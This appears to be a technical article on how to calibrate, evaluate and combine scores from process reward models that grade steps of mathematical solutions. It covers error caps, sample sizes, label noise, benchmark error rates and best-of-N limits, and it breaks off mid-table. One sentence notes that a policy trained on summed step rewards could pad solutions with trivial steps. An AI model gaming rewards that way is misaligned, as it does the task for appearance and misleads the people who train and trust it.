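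Let q be the score exceeded by exactly a fraction a of all flawed steps. A threshold below q passes too many flawed steps, and Tₖ is below q only if at least k of the n held-out scores are below q. Each held-out score has a probability of 1 − a of being below q, so the number below q follows a binomial distribution, and v(k) is the probability that this number is at least k. If the scores have no ties, v(k) is exactly the probability that Tₖ passes too many flawed steps. With ties, that probability can be lower than v(k) but not higher.

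Raising k makes the threshold stricter and v(k) smaller. Choosing the smallest k that meets the tolerance keeps β as low as the guarantee allows. The table shows how many held-out flawed steps may score above the threshold when a and δ are both 5%.

| Held-out flawed steps | Number that may pass | Observed α |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 16 | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% |

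With fewer than 59 flawed steps, the guarantee is impossible. The strictest available threshold is the highest held-out score, Tₙ, for which the formula reduces to v(n) = (1 − a)^n. The sample must therefore satisfy

(1 − a)^n ≤ δ, or n ≥ log δ / log(1 − a)

With δ at 5%, this means 29 flawed steps for a 10% cap, 59 for a 5% cap and 299 for a 1% cap. If only a tenth of steps are flawed, someone has to label about 590 steps to find 59 flawed ones, and about 2,990 to find 299.

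When the protected class is rare, there may be too few cases to meet these minimums. Tong, Xia and colleagues give the example of a lung cancer data set with 31 cases of the rarer type, when a 5% cap would need 59 held-out cases. Their alternative has no minimum sample size because it assumes that the data in both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, and calculates the threshold from estimates of the mean and variance. Its guarantee depends on that assumption, which a user would have to check for a PRM's scores.

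The umbrella algorithm's guarantee does not depend on the quality of the grader. Even a grader that scores steps at random can meet a 5% cap, but it would flag about 95% of sound steps. The guarantee covers only α, so the user still has to measure β on sound steps.

### A cap implies a price

Every cap corresponds to some cost ratio, even when the user chooses it without knowing the costs. In the 10,000-step example, a cap of 0.20 leads the grader to flag the 24% and 60% groups. Flagging those groups also minimizes the total cost when a false acceptance costs between about 3 and 49 times as much as a false rejection. That cap does not suit a user who would reject every ratio in that range.

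Li and colleagues show that, for a calibrated grader, a threshold of t on the probability that a step is sound gives the same decisions as setting the costs of a false acceptance and a false rejection in the ratio t to 1 − t. If the umbrella algorithm returns a threshold of 0.99, for example, the user is in effect treating a false acceptance as 99 times as costly as a false rejection.

The implied ratio also depends on how common flawed steps are. In the example with two normal distributions, a 5% cap implies a cost ratio of about 3.6 to 1 when half the steps are flawed, but about 33 to 1 when a tenth are. A fixed cap therefore puts more weight on each false acceptance as a policy improves and makes fewer mistakes. A user whose costs stay the same would relax the threshold instead.

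Looking at the whole ROC curve before choosing a cap helps, because a small change in the cap can greatly increase the other error rate. In the 10,000-step example, lowering the cap from 0.16 to 0.15 would force the grader to flag every step, unless it passed some at random. Tong, Feng and Li propose a version of the curve that shows, for each cap, a range for the share of the other class that the classifier gets right. They applied it to forecasts of state-led mass killings, with 60 onsets among 6,365 observations. A user who wanted to limit false alarms to 40% could use the curve to choose a cap of about 20% on missed onsets.

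Li and colleagues also developed TUBE-CS, which uses costs to meet a cap on type I error. It trains a classifier at each of several cost ratios, estimates an upper bound on each classifier's true type I error, and picks the lowest type I cost whose bound is under the cap. To estimate the bound, it splits the data at random several times, measures how far the training error falls below a cautious estimate from held-out items, and corrects for that gap. The final classifier can train on all the data, whereas the umbrella algorithm has to hold some back.

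In Li and colleagues' simulations, both methods were designed to stay within a 5% cap in at least 90% of runs. The umbrella algorithm exceeded the cap in 2% to 6.5% of runs. TUBE-CS exceeded it in 1% to 10.5% of runs with three types of classifier, but in 19.5% with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. TUBE-CS generally had a lower type II error. Li and colleagues recommend the umbrella algorithm when the cap must hold, and TUBE-CS when data are scarce and the user can accept a looser guarantee. But TUBE-CS would require retraining a large PRM for every cost ratio and every split, which would take a lot of computation, while the umbrella algorithm needs only the scores of a finished grader.

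### Sound, neutral and flawed steps

Some data sets, such as PRM800K, have a third label, "neutral", for steps that are correct but do not help. Tong, Feng and Li outline a version of their algorithm for three classes ranked by priority, which would fit these labels. The grader estimates the probability of each label for every step. It labels a step flawed if its probability of being flawed reaches a threshold set using held-out flawed steps. It labels a remaining step neutral if its probability of being neutral reaches a second threshold, set using held-out neutral steps, and labels the rest sound.

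A user could then allow the grader to miss up to 5% of flawed steps and to label up to 20% of neutral steps as sound. The 20% cap would not limit how many neutral steps the grader labels as flawed, because the first threshold also applies to neutral steps.

*Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) allows a separate cap on the error rate for each class. It turns the caps into costs and searches for costs at which the lowest-cost rule meets every cap. The method also checks whether the caps can all be met, since some combinations are impossible.

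### Dependent steps and wrong labels

The umbrella algorithm assumes that the held-out items are independent draws from the protected class, which Tong, Feng and Li name as a limitation. Steps from one solution are not independent, because they share a problem, a writing style and often a mistake. Suppose 59 flawed steps come from only 12 solutions, and the grader always passes or flags all the flawed steps in a solution together. The sample then contains 12 independent results. If the grader's true α is 5%, the chance that it flags all 59 steps is 0.95^12, or 54%, instead of the 5% the formula gives.

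A simple remedy is to use one flawed step per problem, such as the first error in one solution. The guarantee then covers first errors, which may be easier or harder to detect than later ones. Collecting the sample also takes more work, since a 1% cap would need 299 different problems, each with a flawed solution.

Wrong labels can make the threshold too high or too low. If some of the held-out steps labeled "flawed" are actually sound, a good grader will give them high scores, which pushes the threshold up. Suppose 10% of the steps labeled flawed are sound, and the cap allows only 5% of the steps labeled flawed to exceed the threshold. Then at most half of those sound steps can pass, even if every truly flawed step scores low. If they are typical sound steps, the grader will flag at least half of all sound steps.

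The opposite mistake breaks the guarantee. If annotators overlook subtle flaws, the steps with those flaws are missing from the held-out sample, and the grader may miss the same steps. The true α can then be well above the cap with no sign of it in the data. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) presents what it describes as the first umbrella algorithms adjusted for label noise. Such adjustments require some knowledge of how often the labels are wrong and on which items.

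### Guarantees for language-model verifiers

Several recent studies apply related methods to language models, although none of the ones described here caps α for individual reasoning steps.

Conformal calibration, a common approach, also sets a threshold from the ranks of held-out scores. Its usual guarantee is that the error rate meets the cap on average over possible samples, which takes less data. For a 5% cap, 19 held-out items are enough, but the true error rate of the resulting threshold still has a 38% chance of exceeding 5%. *ConformalGuard* (2026) tested this approach on language models used as classifiers, for tasks such as screening emails for phishing. With a 1% cap on false alarms, other ways of setting the threshold missed the target by 1.2 percentage points on average, while conformal calibration stayed within it.

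*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) deals with scores that arrive one step at a time. It monitors a model as it works and stops the run if the scores suggest it will fail. Stopping a run that would have succeeded wastes good work, so the method caps the rate of this error, a false rejection of a whole run. After each step, it estimates how much more typical the scores so far are of failed runs than of successful ones. For each successful run in a calibration set, it records the highest value this estimate reaches, then chooses a threshold from these maxima with the same binomial formula as the umbrella algorithm. Because each run supplies only one number, the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way.

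The labels in these experiments were based on final answers, so a "successful" run could contain flawed steps. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the researchers set the cap at 40%. Treating the verifier's raw scores as probabilities stopped 60% of successful runs, while their method stopped 31% of successful runs and 78% of failing ones. On the MATH problems, where a PRM supplied the scores, early stopping used 84% of the original tokens, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

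Recalibrating the scores did not reliably keep false rejections under the cap either. A calibrated score of 0.3 means that 30% of runs with that score succeed, which does not determine how many successful runs ever score that low. Checking after every step also gives each successful run several chances to be rejected.

The same idea could cap the share of flawed solutions that pass. If a solution passes only when all its steps score above a threshold, its lowest step score determines whether it passes. Applying the umbrella algorithm to the lowest scores of at least 59 flawed solutions, each to a different problem, would cap that share at 5%. This would require labels that show whether a solution contains a flawed step, not just whether its answer is right.

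Other studies cap the share of accepted solutions that are wrong, which is 1 minus precision. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) does so with a binomial bound on a list of thresholds fixed in advance. Users may care most about this share, but it is harder to guarantee from a small sample because only accepted solutions provide evidence about it.

Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, measured this difficulty in seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters, grading only the final answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Each model had between 67 and 158 calibration problems, with one solution per problem. Balaji set the target at three quarters of the model's ordinary error rate and allowed a 10% chance of failure. In 15 of 21 combinations of model and verifier, the standard method found an acceptable threshold in at most 10%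 of random calibration samples and accepted nothing in the other samples.

These refusals can make a guarantee misleading. A method that accepts nothing makes no false acceptances, so every refusal counts as a success. In one of Balaji's simulations, the method found a threshold in only 0.4% of samples, and 69% of those thresholds missed the target. The overall failure rate was still under 0.3%, far below the permitted 10%. The umbrella algorithm does not have this problem, because whether it can return a threshold depends only on the number of held-out flawed steps, not on their scores.

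### When the steps change

All of these guarantees require new items to resemble the calibration items. A cap on α still holds if the proportion of flawed steps changes, but it can fail if the kinds of flaws change. For example, a threshold calibrated on arithmetic slips gives no guarantee about invalid deductions.

Balaji tested this by calibrating thresholds on the grade-school problems and applying them to the same models' answers on other benchmarks, including science questions and logic puzzles. The share of accepted answers that were wrong exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task's error rate was above the target, and in none of the 27 where it was below. This is partly because precision falls when wrong answers become more common, even if α and β stay the same. The verifiers also became less informative. In the median case, the error rate among accepted answers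 was 94% of the rate among all answers to the new task, so accepting only high-scoring answers hardly helped.

Selecting among solutions can break a guarantee even if the task stays the same. Balaji also had two models write 32 solutions per problem and kept only the one with the highest verifier score, which favours wrong solutions that the verifier overrates. In three of the four main combinations, the error among accepted solutions rose from below the target with one sample to 1.12 to 1.52 times the target with 32. In the fourth, which had the strongest verifier, it stayed at about 0.7 times the target. Calibrating on solutions selected in the same way restored the guarantee, but in three of the four combinations the method then accepted at most 0.5% of solutions.

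Training on the grades is likely to cause a similar problem, because each update makes the steps that pass more common, including flawed ones. The old held-out sample may contain few steps like these. A user could recalibrate on flawed steps from the current policy, but each new threshold would apply only to that version. Recalibrating repeatedly also raises the chance that at least one threshold fails. Keeping that chance below 5% over 20 recalibrations means setting δ at 0.25% each time. For a 5% cap on the error rate, this requires 117 new flawed steps per recalibration, or 2,340 in total.

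*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes an alternative that adjusts its thresholds for accepting and rejecting responses as data arrive, with high-probability bounds on the errors. This method can adapt as the policy changes, but it needs a steady supply of trusted labels. Even when errors over a whole run stay within the bound, the error rate can be high for a period after the policy starts producing a new kind of flawed step and before the threshold adjusts.

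## How often current step graders make each error

ProcessBench and PRMBench, two widely used tests of step graders, obtain flawed steps in different ways and combine the two errors into different scores, so the same grader can have very different error rates on each. The results below are mostly for models from 2024 and 2025. Models have since become much better at mathematics, and the strongest current ones probably make fewer errors.

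### ProcessBench

ProcessBench contains 400 solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which are harder. Zheng and colleagues had twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families write the solutions, and chose equal numbers with right and wrong final answers. A grader must name the earliest flawed step or report that there is none. Its score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

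F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of flawed solutions in which the grader correctly identifies the step with the error, and b is the share of sound solutions in which it accepts every step. A grader that accepts everything has a = 0 and b = 1, so its F1 is 0, although the simple average of a and b is 0.5.

Neither accuracy is a step-level rate. To pass a sound solution of n steps, the grader must pass all n. To name the first error, it must pass the k sound steps before the error and then flag the right one. If errors on different steps are independent,

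b = (1 − β)^n and a = (1 − β)^k × (1 − α)

A false rejection can therefore lower both accuracies, while a false acceptance lowers only a.

F1 does not correspond to a fixed cost ratio. For any given pair of accuracies, a small gain in a adds (b/a)² times as much to F1 as an equal gain in b. If a share f of solutions is flawed, this amounts to assuming that

C_FA / C_FR = (b/a)² × (1 − f) / f

where C_FA is now the cost of failing on a flawed solution and C_FR the cost of rejecting a sound one. When a and b are equal, F1 gives them equal weight. Otherwise it gives more weight to the lower accuracy, whatever the user's costs are.

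*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists both accuracies for a range of graders. The table shows some of these graders' accuracies on the easiest and hardest problem sets, in percent, with the average F1 over all four sets.

| Grader | GSM8K, a | GSM8K, b | Omni-MATH, a | Omni-MATH, b | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 32.4 | 91.7 | 14.2 | 73.0 | 31.5 |
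| Skywork-PRM-7B | 61.8 | 82.9 | 14.0 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 62.8 | 96.9 | 36.6 | 90.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 70.0 | 91.2 | 45.2 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 72.0 | 96.4 | 55.2 | 83.0 | 73.5 |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct have nearly the same average F1, but on Omni-MATH GPT-4o rejects 34% of sound solutions and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct only 9%. If half the solutions are flawed, a failure on a flawed solution lowers Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's F1 about 6 times as much as a false rejection does, but lowers GPT-4o's only about twice as much.

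The formulas for a and b also give rough step-level rates for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (Qwen-PRM-7B). The model passes 83% of sound Omni-MATH solutions in full, and these average 7.4 steps, so β is about 2.5% per step. If three sound steps precede a typical first error, α is about 40%. On GSM8K, the same calculation with two preceding steps gives a β of about 0.7% and an α of about 27%. Both rates are higher on Omni-MATH, so longer solutions explain only part of the lower accuracy on harder problems.

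Part of Skywork-PRM-7B's drop may come from its threshold. Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on GSM8K and kept it for the harder sets, where a different one might have worked better.

In the original 2024 tests, o1-mini scored highest, at 87.9. It is a general reasoning model that the researchers prompted to find errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* compared PRMs in September 2026, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall result among them.

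### PRMBench

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* by having GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain particular kinds of error. The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels. On average, 2.1 of the 13.4 steps in a case are flawed, which makes f about 16%. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable. If the rest of the data is similar, up to 8% of cases may have faulty changes, so even a perfect grader could appear to make some errors.

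There are nine categories. Some cover familiar mistakes, such as false statements, contradictions between steps and missing conditions. Two cover redundant steps and circular reasoning, which together make up more than a quarter of the flawed steps. Another contains only correct solutions and tests whether a grader accepts different ways of solving the same problem.

Agrawal and colleagues report how often five graders accept correct steps and reject flawed ones on PRMBench. The table shows these rates converted to α and β.

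| Grader | Passes sound steps | Catches flawed steps | α | β | J | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 78.8% | 4.5% | 0.17 | 60.0 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 69.3% | 4.6% | 0.26 | 65.5 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 16.7% | 0.34 | 64.3 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 26.1% | 47.8% | 0.26 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 41.8% | 17.1% | 0.41 | 66.8 |

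PRMScore, the benchmark's overall measure, uses the more common kind of F1, which combines precision with the share of a class that the grader finds. Averaging the F1 for sound steps and the F1 for flawed steps reproduces the scores in the table to within half a point. A grader that passed every step would score about 46. Human graders scored 83.8, and Gemini-2-Thinking, the best of the 25 models that Song and colleagues tested, scored 68.8.

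PRMScore also weights the two errors differently for different graders. At Qwen-PRM-7B's error rates, one more false acceptance lowers the score about 3.2 times as much as one more false rejection. For Youden's index J, this ratio is about 5.4 on this benchmark, which has 5.4 sound steps for every flawed one. This difference explains why ThinkPRM-7B has a higher J than Qwen-PRM-7B but a slightly lower PRMScore.

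Qwen-PRM-7B's α is much higher on PRMBench than the 27% to 40% estimated from ProcessBench. One reason is that PRMBench counts redundant steps as flawed. Qwen-PRM-7B scores 49.0 in that category, barely more than it would get for passing everything, compared with 78.5 on overconfident false statements. A user who considers true but useless steps sound would not count most of its passes on redundant steps as errors. PRMBench's artificial flaws may also differ from the mistakes models make on their own, and the benchmark includes later errors as well as the first.

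Both benchmarks consist of written mathematics. Pan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MPBench*, test whether graders can identify process errors in multimodal reasoning.

### Mostly positive labels

Four of the five graders in the PRMBench table have a higher rate of false acceptances than of false rejections. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this bias to the shortage of flawed steps in the training data and to the usual cross-entropy loss, which treats each step separately. If the text gives a PRM no evidence of whether a step is sound, the loss is lowest when the score equals the overall share of positive labels. In PRM800K that share is 73.1%, so the step passes a threshold of 0.5. The PRM flags a step only if the step's features are at least 2.7 times as common among flawed steps as among sound ones.

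The evidence that label imbalance is the main cause is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen-PRM-7B on equal numbers of sound and flawed steps, but with the usual loss, α fell only from 69.3% to 67.3%. Balanced labels alone were not enough, though brief fine-tuning may be too weak to undo a bias learned from about 1.5 million training examples. GPT-4o, a general model rather than a PRM, passes 42% of flawed steps, and GenPRM-7B has the opposite tendency.

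### Labels that are wrong in both directions

Many PRMs are trained on Monte Carlo labels, which come from sampled continuations. As in the pen problem, a flawed step can get a good label if the policy recovers from it, and a sound step can get a bad label if the policy makes a mistake later. A PRM trained on these labels learns to make both errors.

In "hard" estimation, a step counts as sound if at least one of K continuations reaches the right answer. If each continuation succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of a positive label is

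1 − (1 − s)^K

If the policy recovers from a certain flawed step 20% of the time, that step has an 83% chance of a positive label with eight continuations. A sound step in a problem so hard that the policy succeeds only 5% of the time has a 34% chance, so it gets the wrong label about two times in three. With 32 continuations, the sound step's chance rises to 81%, but the flawed step's rises to 99.9%. Extra sampling therefore mislabels fewer sound steps but more flawed ones.

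"Soft" estimation labels each step with the share of its continuations that succeed. In this example, the flawed step would get a label near 0.2 and the sound step a label near 0.05, and more sampling would not correct this.

Xie and colleagues found that hard-estimation labels agreed with human labels on only 61% to 67% of PRM800K steps, depending on which of seven Qwen models wrote the continuations. Using a larger model did not raise agreement, which was 63% with a general 32-billion-parameter model and about 66% with 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics models. A stronger model fails less often after sound steps, but it may also recover more often from flawed ones.

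To reduce false acceptances in the labels, Xie and colleagues had a language model look for successful continuations that explicitly corrected the step in question, and they counted these as failures for that step. This raised agreement with the human labels to between 67% and 71%.

The correction doesn't fix bad labels on sound steps, so the researchers added a second stage. They trained a PRM, replaced any label that differed from its score by more than a set amount, and repeated the process. This assumes that a large disagreement means the label is wrong. If the PRM is wrong instead, for example because it gives a high score to a plausible but flawed step, the procedure can overwrite good labels.

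Even so, the resulting PRM graded both flawed and sound solutions in ProcessBench more accurately than a PRM trained on the original Monte Carlo labels. On Omni-MATH, accuracy rose from 12.9% to 32.9% on flawed solutions and from 54.6% to 61.9% on sound ones. Average F1 over the four sets rose from 30.4 to 57.4, close to the 56.5 that Zheng and colleagues obtained by fine-tuning a similar model on PRM800K's human labels.

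Labels from a language model can have a similar problem if the model sees the correct final answer. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) found that such a model tended to approve flawed steps in solutions with the right answer and to reject sound steps in solutions with the wrong one. In the paper's own method, which does not need the answer, the model checks each solution 16 times and a majority vote decides the label of each step. A PRM trained on these labels had an F1 of 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 66.4 for one trained on labels made with the answer in view. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled by hand, the majority vote matched their labels 89% of the time, and a single check 76%.

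### PRISM's contrastive training

Agrawal and colleagues developed a training method called PRISM to reduce false acceptances without new human labels. It trains a PRM on pairs of possible next steps, one sound and one flawed, that follow the same earlier steps. If their scores are r⁺ and r⁻, the loss is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where σ is the function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. Suppose the sound step scores 0.85 and the flawed one 0.80. Cross-entropy pushes the flawed step's score strongly towards 0, even though it may share most of its reasoning with the sound step. The contrastive loss only widens the gap between them.

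PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. The researchers increased this to about 220,000 by also using later steps from the same solution as flawed alternatives. In the pen problem, for example, the true statement that each friend pays 8 dollars would count as flawed immediately after step 1, because the solution has not yet applied the discount. This method may teach the PRM to reject valid steps that skip some working, which would raise β.

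Training starts with pairs that the PRM already separates clearly and moves on to pairs with closer scores. PRISM discards pairs in which the flawed step had the higher score as too difficult to learn from reliably, which leaves about 132,000 pairs. The discarded pairs include the flaws that fooled the PRM most, so PRISM may do little about those.

The table compares versions of Qwen-PRM-7B on PRMBench.

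| Training | α | β | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3% | 4.6% | 0.26 |
| Cross-entropy, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% | 0.27 |
| Contrastive loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.6% | 0.31 |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% | 0.40 |

The cross-entropy version used the enlarged data but hardly improved, so changing the loss function seems to matter. Agrawal and colleagues also compared PRISM with the original PRM across a range of thresholds and found that PRISM had a better trade-off. The same method lowered α for ReasonEval-7B from 78.8% to 61.7% and raised β from about 4.5% to 13.6%.

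Whether PRISM is worth using depends on the costs and the flawed share. Compared with the original PRM, it removes false acceptances equal to 0.222f of all steps and adds false rejections equal to 0.081(1 − f). At these thresholds, the change pays if

C_FA / C_FR > 0.36 × (1 − f) / f

The necessary ratio rises quickly as flawed steps become rarer.

| Flawed share | Necessary cost ratio |
|---|---|
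| 26.9% (PRM800K, with neutral steps counted as flawed) | 1.0 |
| 15.7% (PRMBench) | 1.9 |
| 12% (PRM800K, with neutral steps counted as sound) | 2.7 |
| 5% | 6.9 |

PRISM is therefore most useful for a policy that makes many mistakes.

The results on ProcessBench are less favourable. On OlympiadBench, three rounds of PRISM training raised accuracy on flawed solutions from 54.6% to 58.5% but lowered accuracy on sound ones from 85.5% to 72.6%. F1 fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench and also fell on Omni-MATH. Sound OlympiadBench solutions have 8.7 steps on average, so their lower accuracy could be explained by an increase in β from about 1.8% to 3.6% per step. If half the solutions are flawed, the change is worthwhile only if missing the first error is more than 3.3 times as harmful as rejecting a sound solution. On GSM8K, where solutions are shorter, it needs to be only about 1.1 times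 as harmful.

Agrawal and colleagues still favour the trade, citing a theorem and better results when PRISM guides a search.

### Error rates change with the generator

A grader's error rates also depend on which model wrote the solutions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested this with 14 open models and GPT-4o, having each one solve problems and check solutions. The verifier saw a problem and a full solution but no reference answer, wrote out its reasoning, and then judged the solution correct or incorrect. The researchers compared these verdicts with the final answers, so the error rates apply to whole solutions, not steps.

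Stronger generators made mistakes that were harder to catch. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, so α rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Differences in problem difficulty do not explain this, because the comparison used only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, and sampled one wrong solution per problem from each.

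With an α of 0.83, J cannot exceed 0.17, so the verdicts do little to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. If half of each generator's solutions were correct and the verifier made no false rejections, about 76% of the solutions it accepted from Llama-3.1-8B would be correct, but only about 55% of those from Qwen3-32B.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak models make superficial mistakes more often. They had GPT-4.1-mini search nearly 99,000 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical errors and missing final answers. These were less common in wrong solutions from stronger generators. A strong model might overlook a case early on and reason consistently from there, which leaves no obvious sign of the mistake. Verifiers that reasoned at length before giving a verdict also caught fewer errors by stronger generators.

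False rejections depended more on problem difficulty. Gupta and Joshi, citing Zhou and colleagues, report that verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so when they get a hard problem wrong, they may reject a correct solution. In the hard set, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections involved this kind of mistake. For most verifiers, α showed no clear relationship with difficulty.

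These results may not hold for step graders. On ProcessBench, both accuracies are lower on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K for every grader in the table, which fits the finding that harder problems lead to more false rejections. But the two sets also differ in their generators, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a stronger generator. *Hard2Verify*, a 2025 benchmark that Zhou and colleagues cite, covers step-level checking of open-ended frontier mathematics and may be better for testing that effect.

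A grader can also appear to get worse when only the measurement has changed. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied verifiers that check one requirement, such as the format of the answer, when the evaluation is based on whether the whole output succeeds. As a policy learns to meet that requirement, most remaining failures have other causes, which the verifier was never meant to detect. If a share q of failures already meet the requirement, even a perfect verifier has an area under the ROC curve of only

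1 − q/2

In the GSM8K experiment, q rose from 0.16 to 0.96 during training. A perfect format checker's figure would therefore fall from 0.92 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The learned checker's figure fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although it still distinguished format failures from successful outputs almost perfectly.

Evaluating an arithmetic checker by final answers while the policy's arithmetic improved would create the same problem. Testing the checker on steps with known arithmetic mistakes avoids this. The rise in α that Zhou and colleagues found has a different cause, because they had their verifiers judge whole solutions and compared those judgments with the final answers.

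## From step grades to chosen solutions

To return one answer, a system has to combine the grades of individual steps into a judgement of each whole solution. The simplest rule accepts a solution only if every step passes. Suppose a solution has T steps, k of them flawed, and the grader's errors on different steps are independent. The solution then passes with probability

α^k × (1 − β)^(T − k)

A sound solution has no flawed steps (k = 0), so it passes with probability (1 − β)^T. With 20 steps and β = 0.05, only 36% of sound solutions pass. To pass 90% of them, the grader would need a β of about 0.005. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.05, 11% of 20-step solutions with one flawed step pass, as do 4% of those with two.

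False rejections also remove flawed solutions, because most steps in a flawed solution are usually sound. If β fell to 0.005 and α stayed at 0.3, the share of one-flaw solutions that pass would rise from 11% to 27%. At either value of β, a sound solution is a little over three times as likely to pass as a one-flaw solution of the same length. This ratio is (1 − β)/α at any length, and with k flawed steps it becomes ((1 − β)/α)^k. Length therefore affects how many solutions pass much more than how well the rule separates sound solutions from flawed ones.

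Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose a grader flags half of all sound steps in the 10% of solutions written in one style, and never flags a sound step elsewhere. Its average β is still 0.05, but about 90% of sound 20-step solutions pass instead of 36%, because the false rejections are concentrated in that 10%. Correlation among false acceptances makes solutions with several flaws more likely to pass. If a grader misses 30% of flaws, and always catches or misses both flaws in a solution together, 30% of two-flaw solutions get past the check on their flawed steps, compared with 9% if the errors are independent.

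### Combining step scores

When the grader gives scores instead of verdicts, the system needs a rule that turns each solution's step scores into one number. The table shows four such rules applied to three invented solutions.

| Solution | Minimum | Product | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound, 10 steps scoring 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 9.4 |
| B: 3 sound steps scoring 0.95, 1 flawed step scoring 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 3.6 |
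| C: 19 sound steps scoring 0.99, 1 flawed step scoring 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 19.0 |

Only the minimum ranks the sound solution first. But it also magnifies the effect of false rejections, because one low score determines a solution's overall score, however high the others are. If the grader mistakenly gave one of A's steps 0.5, B would have the highest minimum.

The product has the same weakness and also penalizes long solutions. Every score below 1 lowers the product, so slightly low scores on sound steps compound as a solution gets longer. Solution B has the higher product because it has fewer steps. The geometric mean, which is the T-th root of the product, removes this effect of length and would rank A first.

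Taking the mean of the step scores makes it more likely that a flawed solution is accepted. The grader correctly gave C's flawed step a score of 0.20, but 19 good scores outweigh it. With the sum, every step that scores above zero raises the total, so a long solution can win even if the grader catches its flaw. Padding a solution with trivial steps would also raise its sum, which is a serious problem when a policy trains on summed rewards.

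Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared the rules on 23 sets of mathematics problems. They sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, scored the steps with Qwen-PRM-7B, and checked the final answer of the solution with the highest combined score. Accuracy was 72.7% with the last step's score alone, 72.2% with the minimum, 72.1% with the mean and 72.0% with the product. None of these differences was statistically significant. Taking the most common answer without using the PRM gave 71.4%, which was better than the sum (67.6%) or the maximum (68.8%).

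The best rule also depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, the product or the minimum makes sense. If a PRM was trained on sampled continuations, each score estimates the chance of eventual success, and the last score takes the whole solution into account. Multiplying these estimates counts the same doubt several times. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that the last score worked clearly better for several PRMs trained on continuations, but worse for those trained on labels from humans or language models. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) and *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found the same pattern. For a grader of step validity, *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) found the minimum far better than either kind of mean.

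Two rules can answer nearly the same number of problems correctly while often choosing different solutions. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) compared the product with the geometric mean on fixed pools of 32 solutions per problem. With Qwen-PRM-7B as the grader, the two rules answered 372 and 369 of 500 MATH-500 problems correctly, but they chose different solutions on 216 of them. Zheng also copied a solution in each pool, removed one step from the copy, and replaced another solution with it. Averaged over seven graders and two problem sets, this edit changed the product's choice 9.6 percentage points more often than the geometric mean's. For Qwen-PRM-7B, the gap was one or two points.

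### The ceiling on best-of-N

In best-of-N selection, the system samples N solutions to a problem and returns the one the grader rates highest. The simplest case to analyse is a grader that only accepts or rejects, with the system returning a random accepted solution. From here on, α and β are error rates for whole solutions. If a share s of the policy's samples is correct, the share of accepted solutions that are correct is the grader's precision, calculated as for steps:

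s(1 − β) / [s(1 − β) + (1 − s)α]

The denominator, q, is the chance that a sample passes, so the chance that at least one of N independent samples passes is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Multiplying that chance by the precision gives the probability that the system returns a correct solution, if returning nothing counts as a failure. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula and extends it to several policies at once. As N grows, the chance that at least one sample passes approaches 1, so the success rate approaches the precision but cannot exceed it.

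Agrawal and colleagues use this limit to argue that false acceptances keep accuracy below 1, while false rejections only slow convergence. In their theorem, if α is above zero and β is zero, accuracy levels off at s/[s + (1 − s)α], which is below 1. If α is zero and β is below 1, accuracy approaches 1.

The theorem is correct, but it does not cover graders that make both errors, and nearly all graders do. The table gives the formula's results for s = 0.3.

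| α | β | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
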